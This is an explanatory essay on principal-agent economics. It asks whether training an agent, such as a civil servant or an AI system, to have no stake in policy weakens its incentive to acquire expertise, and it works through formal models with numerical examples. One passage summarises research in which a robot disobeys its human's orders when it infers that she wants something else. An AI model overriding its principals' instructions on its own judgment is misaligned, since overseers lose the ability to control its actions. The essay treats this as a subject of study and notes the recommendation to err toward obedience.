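# Whether removing an agent's stake in policy weakens its incentive to acquire expertise

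## Experts who must first learn, and why their motives matter

Legislatures, managers and courts decide many things they do not understand well, so they turn to experts. Economists and political scientists study this arrangement as a relation between a principal, the party for whose benefit someone makes the decision, and an agent, who can learn about the decision and then either advises the principal or decides in the principal's place. The principal wants the agent to know the subject and not to use the decision for the agent's own ends. An obvious way to prevent such misuse is to choose or form agents with no personal stake in the outcome. Some theoretical work suggests that this can weaken the agent's incentive to learn, because its own interest in the outcome may be what motivates it to do so. The question extends to AI systems, since their developers can try to train them to have no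 preference about the decisions they advise on.

An official at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) who writes national limits on an industry's wastewater discharges must first learn what the plants discharge and what their equipment can remove. This is because EPA bases the limits on the performance of treatment technologies, not on the risk to the receiving waters, according to its *Industrial Effluent Guidelines*. For its rule on meat and poultry processing, EPA staff visited plants and recorded what each one produced, where its water came from and how it treated its waste. They took screening samples at 7 of 17 facilities and then chose 12 facilities for sampling over several days. Sometimes the agency does not yet know whether there is anything to regulate. EPA's *Industrial Wastewater Studies* lists a 2006 study of tobacco processors that aimed, in part, to determine whether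 the industry's toxic discharges were trivial. Such studies take time, and EPA had two years for each of the 11 industry categories it had to study under a 1992 consent decree (a settlement that a court approves and can enforce).

Here Congress is the principal and the official is the agent. Economists call it delegation when the agent makes the decision, as EPA does when it issues a limit. The agent's discretion is the range of actions open to it. Under advice, the principal hears from the agent and then decides. The Congressional Budget Office, whose economists analyse policy options for Congress, works this way. In an article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation in Washington, one government economist said the role is to "advise you on how this works and then the choice is yours".

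Expertise has long been a main justification for handing decisions to agencies. Tai (2013), in *A Reverse Rationale for Reliance on Regulators*, traces the idea to Max Weber's writings on bureaucracy and James Landis's work of 1938. But the justification doesn't explain how officials acquire their expertise. An engineer who joins the EPA already knows chemistry, which she learned for her own reasons and which many employers would pay for. To learn what comes out of a poultry plant, she must spend months on site visits and laboratory results, and much of that knowledge will be worth little in another job. Her superiors also cannot easily tell how hard she looked. If she reports that a study turned up nothing useful, they may not know whether she searched thoroughly or hardly at all.

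### Neutral competence

Scholars of government call the ideal of the expert without an agenda "neutral competence". Kaufman (1956), in *Emerging Conflicts in the Doctrines of Public Administration*, argued that Americans had shaped their administrative institutions in pursuit of first representativeness, then neutral competence, then executive leadership. A neutrally competent official presents the alternatives without slant and then faithfully carries out whichever one the elected principal chooses. Advocates of the ideal generally did not see it as a rival to democracy. Kaufman reports that they expected better administration to give elected officers more control over policy than the disorderly politics of the day allowed.

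Under the spoils system, the party that won an election handed out government posts to its supporters. Moynihan (2004), in *Protection Versus Flexibility*, describes the remedy that reformers borrowed from Europe and began to put in place with the Pendleton Act of 1883. Candidates would compete for posts by examination, pay and promotion would follow predictable rules, and no one would lose a job for political reasons. The reformers expected these changes to make the service more professional and capable. But an examination tests what candidates already know and gives them no reason to learn about an industry afterwards.

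Neutrality has also meant more than one thing. According to the Cato Institute article, the first reformers used it to mean nonpartisanship and did not ask officials to be neutral about policy goals. The article takes a later, more demanding definition from the political scientist Hugh Heclo, in which officials give their best independent judgment to partisan superiors while remaining "sufficiently uncommitted" to do the same for the next set. An official who cares a great deal about clean rivers can meet the first definition, but it is less clear whether she can meet Heclo's.

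Older theory took expertise as given. On that view, as Gailmard and Patty observe in *Slackers and Zealots* (2007), government had only to find experts, hire them and protect them from political interference. But if officials must work to acquire expertise, it is not obvious why those who do not care about the outcome would do so, so theorists began to model that choice. In Gailmard and Patty's model, such officials never learn. In *Opinions as Incentives* (2009), Che and Kartik found that an adviser who disagrees with the principal about the facts works harder than one who agrees.

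### A running example

We can make the question precise with a simplified version of Che and Kartik's model that adds a term for how much the agent cares about the policy.

Suppose the best limit for the official's industry is a number ω, the state of the world, measured on a scale where the principal's best guess beforehand is 0. The principal's uncertainty about ω follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with variance 1, where variance is the average squared distance from the mean. Someone then chooses an action a, which here is the limit itself. The principal's loss is (a − ω)², so an error of 2 causes four times the loss of an error of 1. The principal's payoff is the negative of this loss.

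The agent's loss from the decision is

θ(a − ω − b)².

The symbol θ is the agent's stake strength, meaning how much it cares about the outcome relative to its cost of learning. The symbol b is its preference bias. If both parties knew all the facts, the principal would want a = ω and the agent would want a = ω + b. An agent can also differ from the principal in its beliefs. If its best guess beforehand is μ where the principal's is 0, then μ is their difference of opinion. An official who wants tighter limits than Congress does, whatever the samples show, has a preference bias. One who wants exactly what Congress wants, but expects the plants to be dirtier than Congress expects, has a difference of opinion. An agent with neither is like-minded. (Che and Kartik use the word for agreement in prior beliefs alone.)

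To look for information, the agent chooses a probability p of success at a personal cost of p², so doubling its chances quadruples the cost. If it succeeds, it observes a signal s, which equals ω plus random noise with variance 1. If it fails, it learns nothing. Its salary is the same either way. The principal also cannot pay the agent for what it learns in the models of Che and Kartik and of Gailmard and Patty.

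The noise in the signal has the same variance as the prior, so the best estimate of ω after a signal lies halfway between the old estimate and the signal. A signal of 1.6 moves the estimate from 0 to 0.8. Learning also reduces the variance from 1 to 1/2. With normal distributions the inverses of the variances add, so the inverse of the new variance is 1 + 1 = 2.

Now take a like-minded agent with θ = 1. Without a signal the best available action is 0, and the expected loss equals the prior variance, 1. With a signal the best action is s/2, and the expected loss falls to 1/2. The signal is therefore worth 1 − 1/2 = 1/2 to the agent. Economists call such a gain, reckoned before anyone knows what the signal will be, the value of information. The agent chooses p to maximise

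p/2 − p².

As p increases, the agent gains at the rate 1/2 and loses at the rate 2p. The agent therefore chooses p = 0.25, where the two rates are equal.

With no chance of a signal, the principal's expected payoff was −1. A 25% chance of a signal raises it to 0.75 × (−1) + 0.25 × (−0.5) = −0.875. Repeating the calculation for other levels of effort shows how the two parties' interests compare.

| Probability of a signal, p | Agent's expected benefit, p/2 | Agent's cost, p² | Agent's net gain | Principal's expected payoff |
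|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 0.125 | 0.0625 | 0.0156 | 0.0469 | −0.9375 |
| 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | −0.875 |
| 0.375 | 0.1875 | 0.1406 | 0.0469 | −0.8125 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.75 |

The agent's net gain peaks at p = 0.25, while the principal's payoff keeps rising down the column. The parties agree completely about which limit to set, but not about how much to find out, because the agent alone bears the cost of the search. If the agent weighed the principal's gain of 1/2 along with its own, it would maximise p − p² and choose p = 0.5, twice the effort. Stephenson (2011) points out the general problem in *Information Acquisition and Institutional Design*: public officials' private incentives to gather information may not match society's interest in their doing so. The like-minded agent never distorts the decision, but it learns less than the principal would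 like, so it is a benchmark for comparing other agents rather than an ideal.

When the agent is like-minded, it makes no difference who decides. An adviser has no reason to hide a signal, since the principal will respond to it as the adviser would, and an official with delegated authority would choose the same action herself. Advice and delegation can lead to different outcomes only when b or μ differs from zero.

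### The argument in five premises

The claim that removing an agent's stake weakens its incentive to learn rests on five premises.

1. The agent does not start with the expertise that the decision requires and has to acquire it.
2. Acquiring it costs the agent something.
3. The agent's interest in the outcome is what repays that cost.
4. Training removes that interest.
5. Nothing else takes its place as a reason to learn.

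If all five hold, the agent learns less and its informational advantage shrinks. That advantage is what the agent knows about the decision that the principal does not.

"Training" in the fourth premise means any process that forms the agent's motives. In a civil service, this might be years of professional schooling in detachment. For an AI system, it is the stage of development in which the developer adjusts the system's behavior. "Cost" in the second premise means anything the agent would rather avoid, such as tedious hours or neglecting other work it prefers.

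In the running example, a signal is worth θ/2 to a like-minded agent with stake strength θ. Setting this equal to the marginal cost 2p gives p = θ/4 (for θ up to 4, where p reaches 1), and the principal's expected payoff is then −1 + θ/8. An agent with θ = 1 searches until p = 0.25, as before. If training halves θ, the probability of a signal falls to 0.125 and the principal's payoff to −0.9375. If training reduces θ to zero, which economists call indifference, the agent does not search at all and the payoff returns to −1, the same as without an expert. An indifferent EPA official would still know the chemistry she learned long ago, but she would not have visited the plants.

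## Four things that removing a stake can mean

The fourth premise was that training removes the agent's interest in the outcome. At least four changes fit that description, and they do not all affect learning in the same way.

Suppose Congress worries that an EPA official will set tighter limits than it wants. It could make her stop caring what the limit is (indifference), which sets her stake strength θ to zero. It could make her want what Congress wants (alignment), which sets her preference bias b to zero and leaves θ unchanged. If the trouble is that she expects dirtier plants than Congress does, it could persuade her to share its expectation (agreement of opinion), which sets the difference of opinion μ to zero. Or it could leave her wishes and beliefs as they are and train her to give way to Congress (deference). An observer might well describe the official as neutral after any of these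 changes.

### Indifference and alignment

The running example shows how different indifference and alignment are. Suppose the agent has delegated authority to set the limit and has a preference bias b but no difference of opinion. Without a signal it chooses a = b, because its best guess of ω is 0 and it wants the limit to be b above ω. With a signal it chooses s/2 + b. Either way it comes as close to its own target as its information allows, so its expected loss is θ without a signal and θ/2 with one. A signal therefore reduces the agent's expected loss by θ/2 whatever b is, and its effort is p = θ/4, the same as for a like-minded agent.

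The bias does not cancel out for the principal. Every limit is b higher than the one the principal would have set on the same information, which adds b² to the principal's expected loss whether or not the search succeeds. The principal's payoff is therefore

−1 + θ/8 − b².

With θ = 1 and b = 0.5, the principal's payoff is −1.125. The principal would do better without the agent, since setting the limit at its own best guess gives −1. If training aligns the agent by removing only the bias, the payoff rises to −0.875 and the agent searches as hard as before. Removing the strength instead makes the agent indifferent, so it stops searching, loses its whole informational advantage, and leaves the principal with −1 at best.

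Delegation beats having no agent only if b² < θ/8. For θ = 1, this means a bias below about 0.35. An agent that cares more searches more, so it can be more biased and still be worth using. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) examines when an AI system is aligned well enough for delegation, given its accuracy and other factors. It criticizes classic models of delegation for assuming that the principal knows the agent's bias, which is unrealistic for AI systems. This criticism also applies to the condition above, because a principal who does not know b cannot check whether b² is less than θ/8.

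Partial training that halves the bias cuts the principal's loss from it to a quarter. If training instead halves θ and leaves b unchanged, the agent searches half as much and still sets the limit too high by b, because nothing in the example offsets its bias. With b = 0.5, the principal's payoff falls from −1.125 to about −1.19, and it approaches −1.25 as θ approaches zero, so the principal does worse with an agent that hardly cares than with one that cares a lot.

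At exactly θ = 0 the agent has no reason to choose one limit over another, so the figure of −1 depends on the assumption that it follows the principal's best guess. Gailmard and Patty faced the same problem and assumed that an uninformed slacker sets the policy that an uninformed zealot would set. A real official would also have reasons to comply that are unrelated to the policy, such as fear of a reprimand, and these would presumably outweigh a weak preference more easily than a strong one. That is a reason to weaken preferences, but only if the principal can notice and punish disobedience.

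An aligned official can be hard to tell from an indifferent one. Suppose an official sets exactly the limit that Congress would have chosen with the same samples. She may want what Congress wants, or she may not care and have simply followed the statute. Her decision doesn't show which, because, as Gailmard and Patty remark, a slacker who had somehow become an expert would also carry out the legislature's ideal policy. Whether she went to the plants when nobody would have noticed her absence would be better evidence.

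In their model, caring about policy and wanting a particular policy are separate parameters, and the absence of a stake prevents learning, rather than the absence of a conflict. Their conclusion that neutral competence cannot last requires some policy conflict between official and legislature. They say in a footnote that neutral competence could last without any conflict, because officials who care about policy would acquire expertise and agree with the legislature about how to use it, but they think such complete harmony is exceptional.

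### Bias and opinion

Alignment is also easy to confuse with agreement of opinion. In this example, higher numbers mean tighter limits. One official wants what Congress wants but expects the plants to be one unit dirtier than Congress does (μ = 1, b = 0). Her colleague shares Congress's expectations but wants every limit half a unit tighter than Congress would (μ = 0, b = 0.5). A signal of 1.6 again moves Congress's estimate to 0.8, so Congress wants a limit of 0.8. The official's estimate moves halfway from 1 to 1.6, so she wants 1.3. Her colleague's estimate is 0.8, and he adds 0.5, so he wants 1.3 too.

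Che and Kartik call the gap that remains after a signal the "interim bias". In the running example it equals μ/2 + b, which is 0.5 for both officials. They show that two advisers with the same interim bias who have put in the same effort have the same incentives to disclose or withhold what they find. Someone who saw only how the two officials handled this signal could not tell which one had the preference bias.

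More evidence would distinguish the official from her colleague. After nine independent signals of the same quality, her original opinion counts for only a tenth of her estimate, and her disagreement with Congress has shrunk to 0.1, while her colleague still wants the limit 0.5 higher. Even before any evidence comes in, she expects the samples to bring Congress round to her view, which gives her, as an adviser, a reason to search that he lacks. A training programme meant to remove a bias could therefore remove this reason if its designers mistook an opinion for a bias.

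The finding that a preference bias has no effect on effort under delegation also holds for an adviser in Che and Kartik's model, provided that the principal sees whatever the adviser finds. If the adviser can hide a signal, a bias increases effort, because the principal is suspicious of a biased adviser who reports nothing and the adviser wants to avoid that suspicion. Removing the bias of such an adviser may therefore reduce effort.

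### Two kinds of deference

An official who has given up her own opinion may look the same as one who merely defers. Suppose she used to expect dirty plants and now writes the limit that Congress's estimates imply. She may have changed her mind, or she may still expect dirty plants but think it is not her place to act on that belief. Congress could find out by asking her to predict the next sample. She will give Congress's estimate if she has changed her mind, and her own if she is deferring only about the limit.

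What deference does to learning depends on what the agent defers to. Suppose first that the principal names a limit i and the agent wants only to carry out the instruction as given. Its loss is

k(a − i)²,

where k measures how much it cares about obeying. The state of the world ω does not appear in this expression. The agent's best action is i with or without a signal, so a signal is worth nothing to it and p = 0, however large k is. An official like this might spend weeks getting the wording of the rule exactly right and never visit a plant. If the instruction is the principal's own best guess, the principal's payoff is −1, just as it was with an indifferent agent that followed the same guess.

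Suppose the agent wants to do what the principal would want if the principal knew the facts. An informed principal would want a = ω, so the agent's loss is k(a − ω)². This is the loss of a like-minded agent with k in place of θ, so this kind of deference has the same effect on learning as alignment. The agent searches with p = k/4, and the principal's payoff is −1 + k/8.

The two can differ when the principal changes. If an election brings in a Congress that wants looser limits, an official who had come to share the old Congress's wishes now has a preference bias, while one who serves the informed wishes of whoever holds office has none. The second official comes close to Heclo's ideal of neutrality.

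In a related debate, political theorists ask whether an elected representative should vote as her constituents prefer (a "delegate") or as she thinks best (a "trustee"). According to *Representation Rethought*, this contrast combines three separate distinctions, concerning the representative's aims, the source of her judgment and her responsiveness, which together give eight types of representative instead of two. The first two distinctions are useful here. An agent that carries out instructions as given takes both its aims and its judgment from the principal. An agent that serves the principal's informed wishes takes only its aims from the principal and has to form its own judgment about the facts, so it has a use for evidence.

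The two kinds of deference are harder to tell apart when the instruction refers to facts. Suppose Congress orders the official to set the limit at whatever level the best equipment can achieve. She cannot obey without finding out what that level is. In the model, i now equals ω, so the agent's loss becomes k(a − ω)² even though the agent cares only about obeying. A principal could apparently get both literal obedience and effort by writing better instructions.

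This works only as far as the principal can state in advance what it wants. An official ordered to sample 12 plants could comply by visiting on days when half the production lines were idle. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) deals with AI agents that make risky choices on a person's behalf, and it attributes misalignment in that setting mainly to the person's inability to articulate her preferences fully. It proposes giving the agent information about the person's actual choices. The difficulty may be worse for decisions with many dimensions, such as a wastewater rule.

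An agent that looks past the instruction runs a different risk, because it can be wrong about what the principal would want. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models a human who repeatedly gives orders to a robot, which can disobey them. The human knows what she values but sometimes gives the wrong order, and the robot tries to infer her values from her orders. The paper's example is a self-driving car, which should yield when its owner takes over because the car is going too fast in snow, but should not let a child switch it to manual by accident.

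"Should Robots Be Obedient?" proves that a robot acting on its best estimate of the human's preferences does at least as well, in expectation, as one that follows every order. Following every order is optimal only if the human always gives the best order. In the paper's simulations, the robot that inferred preferences obeyed less and less as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were right.

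These proofs assume that the robot has a correct model of the human. Milli and colleagues found that if the model omits something she cares about, the robot obeys less than it should and may do worse than a robot that always obeys. They recommend erring on the side of obedience for now. In the running example, an agent that wrongly believes an informed principal would want ω + e sets every limit e too high, and the principal gets −1 + k/8 − e². Serving the principal's supposed wishes then beats literal obedience only if e² < k/8, the same condition as for a preference bias of size e.

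Unlike an EPA official, the robot in this model learns from orders it receives anyway, without extra effort. The theorems therefore compare how well two agents use information they already have. They do not show which agent would work harder to get more.

### Training that cannot separate strength from bias

The calculations so far have changed one thing at a time, but actual training may change several at once. For example, a civil service that discourages its officials from pressing their own views may also discourage them from caring about the subject.

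The following calculation illustrates what could happen then. It is not a finding about any real training. Start with an agent that has θ = 1 and bias b, and suppose training leaves a fraction x of both, so that x = 1 means no training and x = 0 means complete indifference. The agent's strength is now x and its bias is xb. If it has delegated authority, the principal's payoff is

−1 + x/8 − x²b².

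| Fraction left, x | Probability of a signal, x/4 | Principal's payoff if b = 0.25 | Principal's payoff if b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | −0.938 | −1.125 |
| 0.75 | 0.1875 | −0.941 | −1.047 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | −0.953 | −1 |
| 0.25 | 0.0625 | −0.973 | −0.984 |
| 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

When b = 0.5, the principal does best to train away three quarters of the agent's stake, for a payoff of about −0.984. Training helps at first because the harm from bias falls with the square of x, while the benefit from search falls only in proportion to x. Eventually the remaining bias is so small that further training mostly reduces effort. In general, the best fraction of the stake to leave is 1/(16b²), capped at 1, so the principal should not train the agent at all when b is 0.25 or less.

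Even the best coarse training improves on having no agent by only about 0.016, whereas removing just the bias would improve on it by 0.125, to a payoff of −0.875. The first figure depends on the assumption that strength and bias shrink in proportion. If the bias shrank faster, so that a fraction x² of it remained when a fraction x of the strength did, the best x for b = 0.5 would be 0.5 and the payoff would be about −0.953. How much a principal loses by training an agent out of its agenda depends largely on how selective the training is.

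In some models the two cannot be separated. Prendergast (2007), in *The Motivation and Bias of Bureaucrats*, studied officials who decide whether a client gets some benefit or treatment, and concluded that "bureaucrats should be biased". In the 2004 working version, which has the same title, the official's payoff is her wage, minus the cost of any effort to find out what the case deserves, plus v times the client's benefit. The single number v is both her motive and her bias. A patient who may need heart surgery wants it only if he is ill, so an official who cares about him will try harder to get the diagnosis right. A tax evader would rather the official knew less, so an official who sympathises with him has a reason not to investigate, and the principal does better with a hostile official, for whom v is negative. An official with v = 0 gains nothing from being right in either case, although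 the risk of losing a well-paid job may still make her work.

Bias harms the principal less in Prendergast's model than in the running example, because the principal in his model can see what the official has learned and can require her to report it. Her sympathies therefore affect how hard she looks but not what she recommends. The coarse-training calculation has no such safeguard, and the term x²b² is the resulting loss.

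### Paying to change the agent's tastes

In *Bayesian Persuasion under Bias Management*, Ozbek (2026) asks how much a principal should spend on changing what an agent wants. "Bayesian persuasion" is the economic theory of how one party can steer another's decision by choosing in advance what the other will learn. Ozbek adds a second instrument, "bias management", which covers training, workplace culture, screening and internal controls. In one application, a regulator deals with a firm that may be causing serious harm. The regulator can order more revealing audits and can also spend money to make the firm more responsive to what the audits find.

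The model has two possible states, such as high harm and low harm, and two actions, such as cleaning up and doing nothing. The principal first decides how informative the evidence will be, paying more for more informative evidence. Once the result is in, the principal decides whether to pay to shift the agent's taste. The agent then sees the result and chooses an action. In Ozbek's numerical examples, the agent intervenes only if the probability of the high state is at least 0.7, and the largest possible shift in taste lowers that threshold to 0.3.

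Ozbek proves that the principal should either leave the agent's taste alone or shift it just far enough to change the action, because any further shift costs money and achieves nothing. In one numerical example, where the probability of the high state starts at 0.5, the principal buys information only when the cost of shifting the agent's taste is intermediate. When shifting is cheap, the principal pays to get the action it wants and buys no information, and when shifting is very expensive it again buys none. The most informative evidence among the cases Ozbek lists carries only about 0.012 of the 1 bit needed to settle the question.

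So cheaper training can go together with less information in this model too, but the mechanism differs from the one in the five premises. The principal chooses and pays for the information. The agent bears no cost of learning, so a change in its tastes cannot weaken its motive to search. When the principal buys less information, it is because it can now get the action it wants without it. The change in the agent's tastes is also different. In the numerical examples, the agent values the outcome as the principal does, minus a private cost of intervening. Management reduces that private cost, which is closer to lowering b than to lowering θ.

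Ozbek also considers a principal who must choose a single shift in taste before the evidence arrives. This principal never does better than one who can wait, and usually does worse, because it cannot limit the expense to cases where the shift would change the action. Schooling and professional training usually come before the official faces the question she must decide, so this less favourable order is often the realistic one. If the official must also gather the evidence herself, she will decide how hard to look based on the tastes her training has given her.

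## Experts who do not care about policy

Gailmard and Patty's finding that officials who do not care about policy never acquire expertise depends on assumptions about careers and pay that people often omit when they quote it.

### The model

The game has two players, a legislature and an official, and lasts two periods. In each period someone sets a policy x, and the outcome is

y = x + ω,

where ω is a random shock with mean and median zero. For a wastewater rule, x could be the limit as written and y how strict it proves in practice. The legislature wants y to be 0, and its loss is the distance between y and 0. The running example used squared distances and a policy that had to match ω, whereas here the policy has to cancel it.

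The official is either a zealot or a slacker, and only she knows which. A zealot wants the outcome y to equal her preference bias b, which is greater than 0, and her loss is the distance between y and b. A slacker's payoff does not depend on y. So stake strength θ is 1 for a zealot and 0 for a slacker.

Play runs as follows.

1. The legislature sets the official's discretion, a number D. She may choose any policy from −D to D.
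2. She decides whether to become an expert at a cost c. An expert sees ω before choosing the policy, in this period and in the next if she is still in the job.
3. She chooses the policy.
4. She decides whether to leave. Other employers pay w, which is more than the government wage r. If she tries to stay, she keeps the job with probability ρ, which measures how secure her tenure is.
5. If she stays, the legislature sets her discretion again, knowing whether she is an expert. If she goes, a new official replaces her, who is a zealot with probability z.

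Gailmard and Patty also assume that expertise does not raise the outside wage, and that c is greater than the value to a zealot of using expertise for one period but less than the value of using it for two. In their model, a zealot who leaves still cares about the policy her successor makes, and the legislature cannot reward or punish an official for outcomes.

### One period by hand

Suppose ω is +1 or −1 with equal probability and the zealot's ideal outcome is 0.5. If nobody knows ω and the policy is 0, the outcome is +1 or −1, so the legislature's loss is 1. The zealot's loss is 0.5 if the outcome is +1 and 1.5 if it is −1, which also averages 1.

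An expert zealot with discretion D = 1 sets x = −0.5 when ω is +1 and gets the outcome she wants, 0.5. When ω is −1, she would like to set x = 1.5 but is limited to 1, so the outcome is 0, which is what the legislature wants. Each party gets its preferred outcome half the time, and the expected loss of each falls from 1 to 0.25. No other level of discretion is as good for the legislature. With D = 0.5, the expert could not fully offset a shock of −1, and with D = 1.5, she would get an outcome of 0.5 under either shock. The legislature's expected loss would be 0.5 in both cases.

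Expertise is therefore worth 0.75 per period to the zealot and nothing to a slacker, who would earn the same wage with or without it and does not care about the policy result.

### Who learns, and when

Gailmard and Patty show in Lemma 5 that slackers never acquire expertise, however small its cost c. A slacker always leaves after the first period because other employers pay more. Those employers do not pay extra for what she learned in the job, so she would gain nothing from expertise to offset c.

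A zealot's sum is longer. In the first period, expertise saves her 0.75. With probability ρ she can also use it in the second period, but then she gives up w − r in pay. She must also consider what would happen if she left. With probability z her successor would be another zealot, who would become an expert and make the same policy she would have made. Her staying improves the outcome only if the successor would have been a slacker. The most she will pay for expertise is therefore

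0.75 + ρ[0.75(1 − z) − (w − r)].

This is Gailmard and Patty's condition for a zealot to invest, with the example's numbers. Suppose w − r is 0.1 and c is 1.1.

| Chance of keeping the job, ρ | Most she will pay if z = 0.2 | If z = 0.5 | If z = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| 0.9 | 1.20 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

Only one entry exceeds 1.1. The zealot becomes an expert if her job is secure and most potential successors are slackers.

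The calculation assumes that an expert also has D = 1 in the second period. If the legislature gave her no discretion then, she would have to set x = 0 whatever she knew, so she would leave for the better wage. Expertise would then be worth only the 0.75 it saved her in the first period. The prospect of later discretion therefore makes learning worthwhile for her. Gailmard and Patty describe discretion as a substitute for money that works only on zealots.

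Gailmard and Patty's Proposition 1 shows that secure tenure makes a zealot willing to put more effort into acquiring expertise. Someone who may lose the job after the next election has less reason to acquire expertise that is useful only in that job. Critics of the civil service often blame job protection for its inefficiency, and Gailmard and Patty agree that it removes one way of making people work. Tenure alone does not motivate anyone, since a slacker with a guaranteed post still has no use for expertise.

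### Clerkship or politicized competence

The legislature gives no discretion to an official it knows is not an expert. She knows no more than it does, and she would move the policy towards her own ideal. A new official might turn out to be either type, so the legislature generally hedges and gives her less discretion than it gives an established expert. (The example hides this. With ω at +1 or −1, an uninformed official who moves the policy by 0.5 makes one error larger and the other smaller by the same amount.)

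Whether the legislature can observe expertise doesn't matter much, because only an expert zealot would accept the lower government wage for a second period. Anyone who wants to stay therefore reveals that she is an expert zealot.

According to Proposition 3, two outcomes are then possible. In the first, which Gailmard and Patty call a "regime of clerkship", following the political scientist Daniel Carpenter, officials have no discretion, learn nothing and leave after one period. In the second, "politicized competence", zealots become experts, try to stay, and use their discretion to move policy towards what they want. The legislature would most like slackers to become experts and faithfully carry out its wishes, but this is impossible because it has nothing to offer them in return for learning.

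Clerkship is not always a failure, because if ω hardly varies, expertise adds little and the legislature does better to set the policy itself. Clerkship also results if tenure is very insecure, expertise is too hard to acquire, or government pay is too far below what other employers offer.

### Caring and disagreeing

Gailmard and Patty's proof does not require an expert to disagree with the legislature, which is why they allow that officials who care about policy and agree with the legislature could be neutrally competent. Their abstract could easily be misread on this point because it calls neutral competence "inconsistent with strategic incentives of bureaucrats". The more careful summary in lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare does not mention disagreement. It is that expertise will emerge only if discretion rewards it, and only among zealots, "in the absence of direct monetary incentives".

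In the example, zealots would be keener to learn the closer their views were to the legislature's. With D = 1, expertise is worth 1 − b/2 per period to a zealot whose ideal outcome is b, for any b up to 2. That is 1 if she agrees with the legislature, 0.75 if b is 0.5, and 0.5 if b is 1. The legislature gains exactly as much from her expertise as she does. Disagreement reduces the value of her knowledge because the legislature caps her discretion to contain her bias, and in half the cases the cap stops her from choosing the policy she wants. An official who agreed with the legislature would never want to go beyond the cap.

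This makes alignment much better than indifference. With ρ = 0.9 and z = 0.2, a zealot with b = 0 would pay up to 1.63 for expertise, one with b = 0.5 would pay up to 1.20, and a slacker would pay nothing.

Gailmard and Patty say that more extreme preferences can make a zealot more willing to acquire expertise, because she would hate to be left with less discretion or replaced by a slacker who had it. Suppose a zealot has b = 2 and becoming an expert raises her discretion from 0 to 1. Her expected loss falls from 2 to 1, a larger gain than the 0.75 the moderate zealot gets from the same change. But she now sets x = 1 whether ω is +1 or −1, so she never uses the expertise she acquired to gain authority, and the legislature's loss is still 1. A legislature that foresaw this would not reward her for becoming an expert. When the disagreement is large enough, it offers no discretion, and the result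 is clerkship.

### Too many zealots

In the table, zealots also have less reason to learn when there are more of them. With ρ = 0.9, the most a zealot will invest in expertise drops from 1.20 to 1.00 as the share of zealots rises from 20% to 50%. This is because she can take the better-paid job elsewhere and rely on another zealot to do the work. Gailmard and Patty compare expert administration to a public good, which people enjoy whether or not they helped provide it. In the example, zealots stop investing when they make up more than about 35% of recruits, so an agency that hired only zealots could end up with no experts.

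This result is less secure than the one about slackers because it requires each zealot to expect that her successor, if a zealot, will become an expert. But the successor arrives in the last period, when she would have to give up 1.1 to gain expertise worth 0.75, so she would not acquire it. Gailmard and Patty acknowledge the problem, but treat the two periods as a stand-in for a game that goes on indefinitely, where a new official could use her expertise in later periods.

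Gailmard and Patty's argument also requires zealots to keep caring about the agency's policy after they leave. *Public-Sector Personnel Economics* (Cameron, de Figueiredo and Lewis, 2020) assumes instead that an official takes satisfaction only in decisions for which she is responsible. A zealot then gets nothing from a successor's good work, so she has no reason to leave the work to a successor. This assumption may better fit a career official who moves to another field, while Gailmard and Patty's may better fit one who joins a campaign group in the same field.

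### Skills that other employers want

Lemma 5 depends on the assumption that expertise is worth nothing elsewhere. Gailmard and Patty remark in a footnote that their results hold as long as some of the value of expertise is specific to the job. This claim seems too strong. If expertise costs 1.1 and adds 1.5 to the outside wage, a slacker will acquire it even though some of its value disappears when she leaves. Elsewhere in the article, they give the condition they need, which is that the outside wage must not rise so much with expertise that slackers want to invest.

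How much private employers will pay for expertise gained in government varies from agency to agency, and Cameron and colleagues build their model on this difference. They put meat inspectors, air traffic controllers and managers of mail sorting in one group, because private employers pay little for what they learn on the job. They put antitrust lawyers, bank examiners and NASA's aerospace engineers in the other. An official in their model starts as a clerk and can study to meet a promotion standard. If she meets it, she can become a manager, who devises projects and recommends them to a politically appointed boss. Officials are either zealots, who enjoy this work, or slackers, who want only the wage.

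Where outside employers do not value the expertise, the agency can set the raise so that only zealots study. Suppose reaching the standard is worthwhile only for a benefit above 1, and a zealot values the manager's work at 0.5. A raise between 0.5 and 1 is then enough for a zealot but not for a slacker, who gains only the raise. A raise above 1 would make slackers study too, so money can lead people who do not care about policy to acquire expertise. In this model, though, the agency would gain nothing from it, because devising a project takes effort and a slacker makes none once promoted.

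Gailmard and Patty's slacker would have been more useful, because in their model an expert can act on her knowledge without further effort. Whether that is realistic depends on the job. An official who already knows the right limit may need only to write it down, but one who has finished her plant visits may still have months of drafting left. If the agency needs that drafting, it has to give her a reason to do it as well as the visits.

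Where outside employers do value the expertise, slackers study too, contrary to Lemma 5, and both they and the zealots win promotion. The slackers then leave for better pay, so the agency's only experts are still zealots.

Cameron and colleagues illustrate the contrast with two bureaus of the US Treasury. In 2011, 8.7% of employees left the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which examines banks, and 4.6% left the office that auctions government bonds. Many departures from the Comptroller came in the first ten years of service. Examiners take a demanding professional examination early in that period, and passing it demonstrates their ability to private banks. The pattern fits the model, but the figures cover only two offices in one year and do not show whether the people who left cared less about bank regulation than those who stayed. The model may also understate what the public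 gets from people who leave. Its slackers leave before they do any expert work, whereas an examiner who leaves after six years has presumably examined many banks.

Officials in both kinds of agency acquire more expertise when their interests are closer to their boss's. The boss is then more likely to accept the projects that a zealot likes, so expertise is worth more to the zealot and the agency can set a higher promotion standard. As in the example with b = 0, the best-informed agency is one whose officials care about policy and agree with their boss.

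### Agents who care more than the principal

If agents search because they care about the outcome, a principal might want an agent who cares more than the principal does. In the running example, an agent with θ = 2 cares twice as much as the principal and searches twice as hard as an agent with θ = 1. The principal would prefer an even higher θ because it does not have to do the searching.

In *The Motivation and Bias of Bureaucrats*, the principal should likewise hire whoever cares most about the client if the client wants the right decision, as the heart patient does. For other clients, the best hire can depend on whether they can complain.

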